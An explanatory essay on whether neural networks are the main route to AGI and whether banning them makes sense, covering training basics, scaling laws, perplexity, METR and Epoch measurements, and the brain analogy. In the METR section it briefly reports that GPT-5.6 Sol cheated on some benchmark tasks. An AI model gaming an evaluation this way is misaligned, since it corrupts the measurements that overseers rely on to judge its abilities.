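# Are neural networks the main route to artificial general intelligence, and should they be banned?

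## What neural networks are, and what the two questions ask

An artificial neural network is a computer program that consists of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the program's output with data and correcting the error. Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. So are many programs that sort photographs, transcribe speech and predict the shapes of proteins.

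Several of the companies that build the largest neural networks are trying to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Are neural networks the most likely way to achieve AGI, and should governments restrict or prohibit work on them? The two questions are linked because banning one method prevents AGI only if no other method can produce it.

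### How a network learns

A single unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Take a unit with two inputs, 2 and 3, and weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The sum is (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.3. Most units then apply a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces any negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so here the output stays at 1.3. (Units usually also add a constant, the bias, which training adjusts like any other weight. It is zero in this example.)

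Suppose the right answer for these inputs is 2.0. The output is 0.7 too low, so the error is −0.7. The loss measures how bad the error is, usually by squaring it, which here gives 0.49. Gradient descent, the standard method of correction, calculates how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For this unit, the rate is twice the error times the input, which is 2 × (−0.7) × 2 = −2.8 for the first weight and 2 × (−0.7) × 3 = −4.2 for the second. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and the second weight has more effect because its input is larger.

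With a step size of 0.01, the first weight rises by 0.028 to 0.528 and the second by 0.042 to 0.142. The same inputs now give 1.482, and the loss falls from 0.49 to about 0.27. A step size of 0.1 would have raised the output to 3.12, further from the target than it was at the start. Training repeats this small correction over many examples, and the weights settle on values that work tolerably well for all of them, without anyone writing down the rule that the finished unit applies.

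One unit can do very little, so a network arranges units in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. Without the fixed rule inside each unit, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. To correct a weight deep in the stack, the training procedure multiplies the effects along the path from that weight to the final output. If raising a weight by a tiny amount raises its unit's output by twice that amount, and the final output changes three times as much as the unit's output, then the final output changes six times as much as the weight. Backpropagation does this calculation efficiently for every weight at once, working backwards from the error. The procedure is the same for large networks, which have billions of weights.

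### From the perceptron to the transformer

The idea of a neural network dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nervous system as a network of simple logical elements. Each element adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. They showed that such networks can perform all logical functions. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published the perceptron, a version that adjusts its weights based on examples. His Mark I Perceptron machine learned to classify simple images.

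Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then set out what perceptrons could not do in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. A single threshold unit cannot compute this. Each weight must exceed the threshold for the unit to fire on either input alone, and the threshold must be zero or more for the unit to stay silent when both inputs are 0. The sum of the two weights therefore also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. A network with two layers can solve the problem. One hidden unit computes the sum of the inputs, another computes the sum minus one, with negatives set to zero, and the output is the first minus twice the second. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

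So the limit applied to single layers, and researchers lacked a widely known way to train hidden layers. Several people worked out the mathematics of one method, backpropagation, between the 1960s and the early 1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. To use it, researchers had to replace the old design's hard threshold, which is flat almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Later networks use rules whose output changes gradually. Work on neural networks continued in the years before 1986, some of it on special-purpose computers, though popular histories often treat that period as dead.

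In 2012, a result in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, turned the field towards neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network whose five best guesses missed the right label on 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The method was mostly old, but more labelled images were available and the team used graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once.

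Progress in language took another five years. The leading language networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word after another, which made training slow. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed a design without recurrence, the transformer. On a standard English-to-German translation test, it beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and it took much less time to train.

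A transformer has three main parts, as *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) sets them out: a code for each word's position, ordinary layers of the kind described above, and attention. Attention is the new part. For every token (a word or a piece of one) the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get a relevance score for each, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. In symbols:

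Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here softmax is the function that turns scores into shares, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing too large. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 after this division, they get shares of 0.88 and 0.12. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the network can learn to give "cat" a large share when it processes "it". Transformers run several such comparisons side by side, each with its own weights, which *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) calls multi-head attention. The design suits GPUs well because the network can process all the tokens of a training text together.

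### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A new transformer produces gibberish until training sets its weights. Most of that training is pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which is about 1.61 for a probability of 20% and about 0.69 for 50%. The right token is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use a large part of the written internet. Predicting text well turns out to require a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. But a pretrained network only continues documents, and it may well continue a question with more questions.

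Reinforcement learning changes how the program uses what it has learned. The model makes several attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The score may come from a second network trained on people's judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Since nobody has to give the network an answer to copy, it can arrive at methods that were not in its training text. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, reason at length before answering, and carry out tasks on a computer. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, on the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, reports that the company credits advances in both kinds of training. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, no matter how many conversations the model has.

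### Three claims that sound alike

People who discuss the route to AGI often run together three claims that differ a good deal in strength.

The broadest claim is that neural networks can reach AGI. It covers any trained network, whatever its design or data, including designs nobody has thought of yet. A narrower claim is that large language models can reach AGI. These are networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. The Toronto image classifier was a neural network but not a language model. The narrowest claim is that enlarging present models is enough, with the same designs and training methods but more computing power and data. This claim implies the two broader ones, but someone who rejects it could still think that a neural network will reach AGI, perhaps with a new kind of memory or with training on video instead of text.

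A much-quoted survey shows how easily the claims are confused. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the work of a panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The panel also surveyed the wider community, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. TechSpot reported this, accurately enough, as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models, while The Decoder ran it under a headline about scepticism towards language models. The question was about scaling all current AI approaches, so a respondent who expected a redesigned neural network to reach AGI in ten years could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The answers date from before the spring of 2025 and came mostly from universities. Van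 der Weij, in a short summary of the survey, puts the academic share at 67% and the corporate share at 19%.

### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" also causes confusion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. More definitions have appeared since, and the same machine can count as AGI under one of the three below but not under another.

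OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The Charter does not limit work to desk jobs, and if nursing and plumbing count, it will be hard for a program without a capable body to qualify.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the mind of a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides the leading psychological model of human abilities into ten components, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is consistent with their weights staying fixed after training. AGI requires 100%, and the paper cautions against reading too much into the total, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing new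 memories would have a kind of amnesia.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle-like tests of AI, defines AGI by a system's ability to learn. The idea goes back to the researcher François Chollet. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), he characterised AGI in 2019 as efficiently acquiring new skills on problems the system had not been prepared for. In the foundation's current wording, an AGI can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a system's existing knowledge counts for little compared with how much experience it needs to learn something new.

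On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on unfamiliar games without instructions when it had to rely on its own notes between moves, and 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Within these games, that comes close to meeting the learning definition. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

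The evidence was more mixed when judged against OpenAI's own definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists scores of 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows, and notes that the launch materials made no formal claim to AGI. Brockman did not say which definition he had in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) criticizes him for this, along with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier.

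If Brockman is right, neural networks have already reached AGI, which answers the question of the route. By the well-educated-adult standard, the systems of 2025 were a little over halfway there, but a score from 2025 can't be used to judge Astra. None of the three definitions mentions neural networks, so none decides by wording alone whether they are the main route. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately leave aside how a system works and compare its performance on ten mental faculties with that of a sample of adults.

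Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A law that bans only superintelligence could therefore still allow AGI.

### What a ban could forbid

"Banning neural networks" can mean at least four things. Taken literally, it means banning a method. Such a law would cover spam filters and software that reads medical scans as well as Astra, but it would not cover programs that reason from hand-written rules, however capable they became.

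A ban on scale usually sets a compute threshold, which is the maximum number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train one system. OpenAI trained Astra in what it called its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. A threshold could forbid a run like that while allowing almost all smaller ones. It would apply to any system whose training exceeded the limit, whether or not the system was a neural network.

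Legislators could instead ban a capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance, or ban AGI itself. Such a ban would apply to systems of any size built by any method, but someone would have to define the capability and test for it. For AGI, the definition would determine whether the law took effect at once or years from now.

The furthest-reaching option is a ban on a line of research. Unlike the other bans, which restrict what people build or run, it would prohibit experiments or publications on a topic such as more efficient training methods, even if the researchers never built a large system.

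Any of these can be permanent or a moratorium that ends when stated conditions are met. They can also be combined, and a person may consistently favour one and oppose the rest. For example, someone may want a threshold on training runs without wanting to close a university laboratory that trains small networks to recognise birdsong.

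## The argument from speed: what scaling has delivered

The most common reason to expect AGI to be a neural network is the progress of neural networks over the last fifteen years. Adding computation improves them by amounts that developers can estimate in advance, the improvement has been fast, and no other method has a comparable record. People who make this argument conclude that if AGI arrives in the next decade or two, the first one will most likely be a neural network. The most exact evidence for this argument is a formula that predicts how much neural networks improve with added computation.

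### The scaling law

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. The smallest had 70 million weights and the largest over 16 billion. They then looked for a formula that would give a network's final loss, meaning its error in predicting the next token. They proposed:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A / N^α is the error from the network's limited size, and B / D^β is the error from limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these errors shrink as N and D grow. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable.

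The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 usable data points from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the same formula to them. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The error margins were also far too small, since the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

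| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their recommendations. It had 70 billion weights and about 20 training tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants its predicted loss is

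1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

Now make the network and the data ten times larger. The size term falls by a factor of 10^0.3478, which is 2.23, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.3658, which is 2.32. The loss becomes

1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.886.

Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement takes about a hundred times as much computation. It removes more than half of the avoidable loss but lowers the total loss by only 4%. Further scaling dependably lowers the loss, but by less each time. Another tenfold increase in both N and D would bring the loss to 1.848, less than half the previous improvement, for another hundredfold increase in computation.

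With the original constants, the loss in the same example falls from 1.921 to 1.806. That is below the corrected floor of 1.8172, so the old formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute would achieve a loss that the new formula rules out with any amount of compute. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, however, so they may both be right. The enlarged model, with 700 billion weights, is also more than 40 times larger than the biggest network used in either fit. Predicting the next generation of models from a scaling law always requires this kind of extrapolation.

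Practical advice based on the law has held up better than the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit implies about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Hoffmann's team used, whereas the faulty constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method under various disturbances and confirmed its guidance. It also describes a disagreement with an earlier law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, over how to divide computation between network size and data. Much of that disagreement came from whether researchers counted the weights that convert tokens into numbers.

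### Perplexity

Developers often report the same error as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A network that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.386 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In the worked example, perplexity falls from 7.2 to 6.6. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Leading companies had long kept these numbers secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave log-perplexities for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for a model that scored 0.76. The test data are a fixed snapshot of the company's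 own code, kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more regular than prose, so these figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.97.

Pachocki thinks that this one number explains most of what models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to solve them one after another. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. But he writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that the earlier capabilities would appear at the values they did, and that he does not know what the next ones will be. So developers can use the scaling law to predict the loss, but not which skills will come with it.

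Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, models made large gains on nearly every test of ability. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining, above all from teaching models to reason at length before answering. One of the limitations Pachocki himself lists supports this reading: step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity.

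Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens, and the published series may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to guess, and an equally good model gets a worse score. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Microsoft has since reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data and the same tokens, which puts it near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For comparisons with companies that cut text differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring error per byte of text instead of per token.

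Any forecast from the series has two further limits. No one knows the lowest possible score on this code, so no one can say how much improvement is left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. If a mistake is common in the test text, a model that predicts the text well will predict the mistake too. OpenAI nonetheless calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" in *People must remain in control of the future*, and wants the industry to tie limits on development to it.

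### Tasks measured in human time

Tests of what models can do are less tidy than the loss but closer to what people mean by intelligence. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, since the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

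In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger version of the test, with 228 tasks instead of 170. These are some of its estimates, in minutes of human work:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

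The horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These values have shifted slightly since METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026.

By then the test was becoming too easy for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher telling readers that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

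GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

Even the well-measured part of the curve needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for an AI. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to early 2025 somewhat less impressive,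 because it crossed the range where difficulty hardly changes. It does not affect the rise from 60 to 320 minutes during 2025, which was entirely in the range where difficulty climbs.

METR published a new version in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

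### A combined index and a mathematics test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, takes a different approach to outgrown tests. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so old and new models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

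Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, a gain of fourteen points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, close to METR's trend since 2023. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. Both measures also depend on questions with checkable answers.

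The steepest rise was in mathematics. Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can occupy specialists for weeks. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. Epoch found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on those problems in September. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI rounds this to 98% and says the model has reached the test's ceiling. The corrections mean that the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they can't account for most of the difference. The test also can't measure much further progress, since a much better model would get about the same score.

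### More computation or better methods

Part of this progress came from training models with more computation. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. Most of the rest came from better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

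The figure of about threefold a year comes from text prediction. Epoch's researchers fitted a scaling law, with an added term for the date, to the results of more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

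Estimates of about sixfold a year are based on benchmark scores instead of the loss. Researchers put the models on a common scale, such as Epoch's index, and calculate how much less computation a later model needs for the same score. This method measures improvements that perplexity doesn't, such as better training in reasoning.

The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, measure the fall in the least computation any developer has used to match a level of ability that another had already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and copy methods that took others years to find. The leaders can't do this, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast the most advanced models are improving. They are more useful for estimating how long a limit on computation would remain effective.

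If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold, the combined effect is like multiplying computation by 13.5 each year. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in computation accounts for nearly 60% of that gain. If algorithmic progress is sixfold, the combined effect is 27-fold and computation's share drops to about 46%. On either estimate, the improvement depends heavily on both computation and algorithms.

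A public contest shows the effect of better methods more clearly, because the goal and the hardware stay the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. That is a little under sixfold a year over roughly two years. The average step made training only about 4% faster, and two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The model is tiny, though, and techniques that work on it may not help a network thousands of times larger.

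The split between computers and methods is less clean than the arithmetic suggests, since researchers need computation to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experimental computation)^0.45.

If a company doubles the computation for experiments and keeps its labour constant, progress speeds up by 37%. Tadepalli applies this to a finding by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that training computation had not accelerated. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the range as 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to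 the use of AI in research. When Tadepalli accounts for a likely expansion of experimental computation, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Outsiders can't easily determine which estimate is right, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication.

### From better scores to general intelligence

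This shows that neural networks have improved fast on things that people measure. AGI would also have to do work that is hard to measure, and there is less evidence of progress on that.

A model can get better at predicting text without improving at all in some other ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term memories. Nobody could have learned this from the loss curve, and it isn't obvious that a larger model of the same design would do better.

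Benchmarks have a related bias. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived because a program has to be able to score them, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also thinks the human sample is too small and too close to METR's own circle. METR concedes much of the first complaint and says its task times resemble those of a new hire with no knowledge of the project. But automatic scoring also makes these tasks good material for reinforcement learning, so models may be improving fastest on the kind of task the tests contain.

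Data from inside the companies allow a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

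From these data Naam calculates the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined, since an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that METR's outsiders take. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam takes as evidence that real work is much messier than the benchmarks. He also finds that the gap is widening.

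His case is strong against anyone who reads METR's hours as hours of office work, but weaker as an argument that progress is slow. The success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast by any ordinary standard. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. If the new tasks were harder, the figures understate the gain. The low 80% figure alongside 46% success on much longer tasks suggests that the main shortfall is unreliability, since an agent that often finishes half a day's work still fails too often at twenty-minute jobs.

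There is also some evidence that the improvement is general. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the time horizons themselves were very different, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. This is consistent with neural networks improving across many fields while remaining far behind in some, but it doesn't show whether they will catch up in those.

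### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

No rival to neural networks has a comparable record, and there are two possible explanations for this. One comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation win in the end. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first but later held the programs back, and simpler methods overtook them as computers became cheaper. On this view, neural networks are ahead because they turn computation into ability better than hand-written rules do.

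Sutton named two methods that scale this way, learning and search. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on massive search and was not a neural network. So his lesson counts against systems that depend on people writing down what they know, but not against some other method, perhaps not yet invented, that could also use enormous amounts of computation.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued for a less flattering explanation, that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits against the alternatives. Neural networks lost out this way for decades, until researchers moved them from ordinary processors to graphics chips. Hooker cites a network that needed 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, researchers did the same job with two processor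 cores and four graphics chips.

Since then the advantage has grown. Chipmakers now design their products around the multiplications that neural networks need, and software and university courses have also shifted toward neural networks. No rival approach has been tried at anything like the scale of Astra's training run, and a method that needs irregular, branching steps would run poorly on the same machines even if someone funded the attempt.

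Whether neural networks lead on merit or by luck hardly matters for forecasting which method will reach AGI first, since the chips and trained engineers exist either way. A rival would have to be much better to catch up within a decade. But the distinction is crucial when considering a ban. If neural networks lead mainly because of money and hardware, the weak record of other methods is poor evidence that those methods would fail if a ban shifted funding to them.

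### What slowing would look like

The scaling law predicts that gains in the loss will shrink, so shrinking gains alone would not show that progress had stalled. A real break from the law would be a network whose loss stayed well above the value predicted for its size and data, even after the developers had looked for faults. This could still mislead near the loss's unknown floor, where Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability.

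Capability measures would give a plainer signal of a slowdown. Growth in Epoch's index might fall well below 14 points a year, or the doubling time of METR's horizon might return from about four months to seven. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computation. Companies could increase that share very quickly while it was small, but they can't repeat that increase once the share is large.

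By late 2026 the forecast had not clearly come true. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

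A slowdown could also begin in work that no benchmark covers. Scores on checkable problems would keep rising while agents got no better at choosing research directions or reliably finishing twenty-minute jobs. Naam thinks something like this is already visible in OpenAI's figures from June to October.

People outside the companies would probably be late to notice any change in pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the publicly released models are consistent with a single jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration was clear only from models that Anthropic had not yet released.

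## The argument from the brain

The argument from speed depends on a record about fifteen years long. An older argument for neural networks starts from the brain, and it persuaded people when the networks could still do very little. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is the only system known to have general intelligence.
2. The brain is a network of neurons that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them.
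3. Artificial neural networks resemble the brain in the respects that produce its intelligence.
4. Artificial neural networks are therefore the natural route to AGI.

Almost everyone accepts that the brain is a network that learns, though they disagree about how much of its structure is present at birth. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that artificial neural networks resemble the brain. Artificial units and living neurons differ in many ways, and nobody knows which differences matter for intelligence.

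Even if neural networks closely resembled brains, that would not show they are the main route to AGI, because engineers often find it easier to do a job differently from nature. Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* (2023), an essay from a software research company, compares AGI with the car, which replaced the horse although its designers probably paid little attention to horse physiology. The comparison weakens the argument from the brain, but it also weakens the common reply that neural networks can't reach AGI because they are unlike brains, since a network might reach it by methods no brain uses.

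### Networks that predict brain activity

The oldest evidence that neural networks resemble the brain comes from vision. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared networks with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system where neurons respond to whole objects. They measured how accurately classifiers of varying complexity could recognise objects from the neurons' activity or from the outputs of a network's units. At each level of complexity, the newest networks matched the neurons, which no earlier biologically inspired model had done. The researchers left open whether the networks used the same mechanisms as a primate.

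Later studies mostly use a more direct test, Brain-Score. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network. For each recorded neuron, they use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of the network's outputs that best matches the neuron's firing. They then use that sum to predict the neuron's firing for the other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual firing, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

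For some years, networks that classified photographs more accurately also scored higher on this test. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from two monkeys and found that the fit got worse as accuracy on ImageNet rose. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) repeated the comparison with about 370 networks, 111 of them as accurate as people and four more accurate. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy still went with a better fit to monkey neurons. Among the more accurate ones, no choice of design or training explained the differences in fit.

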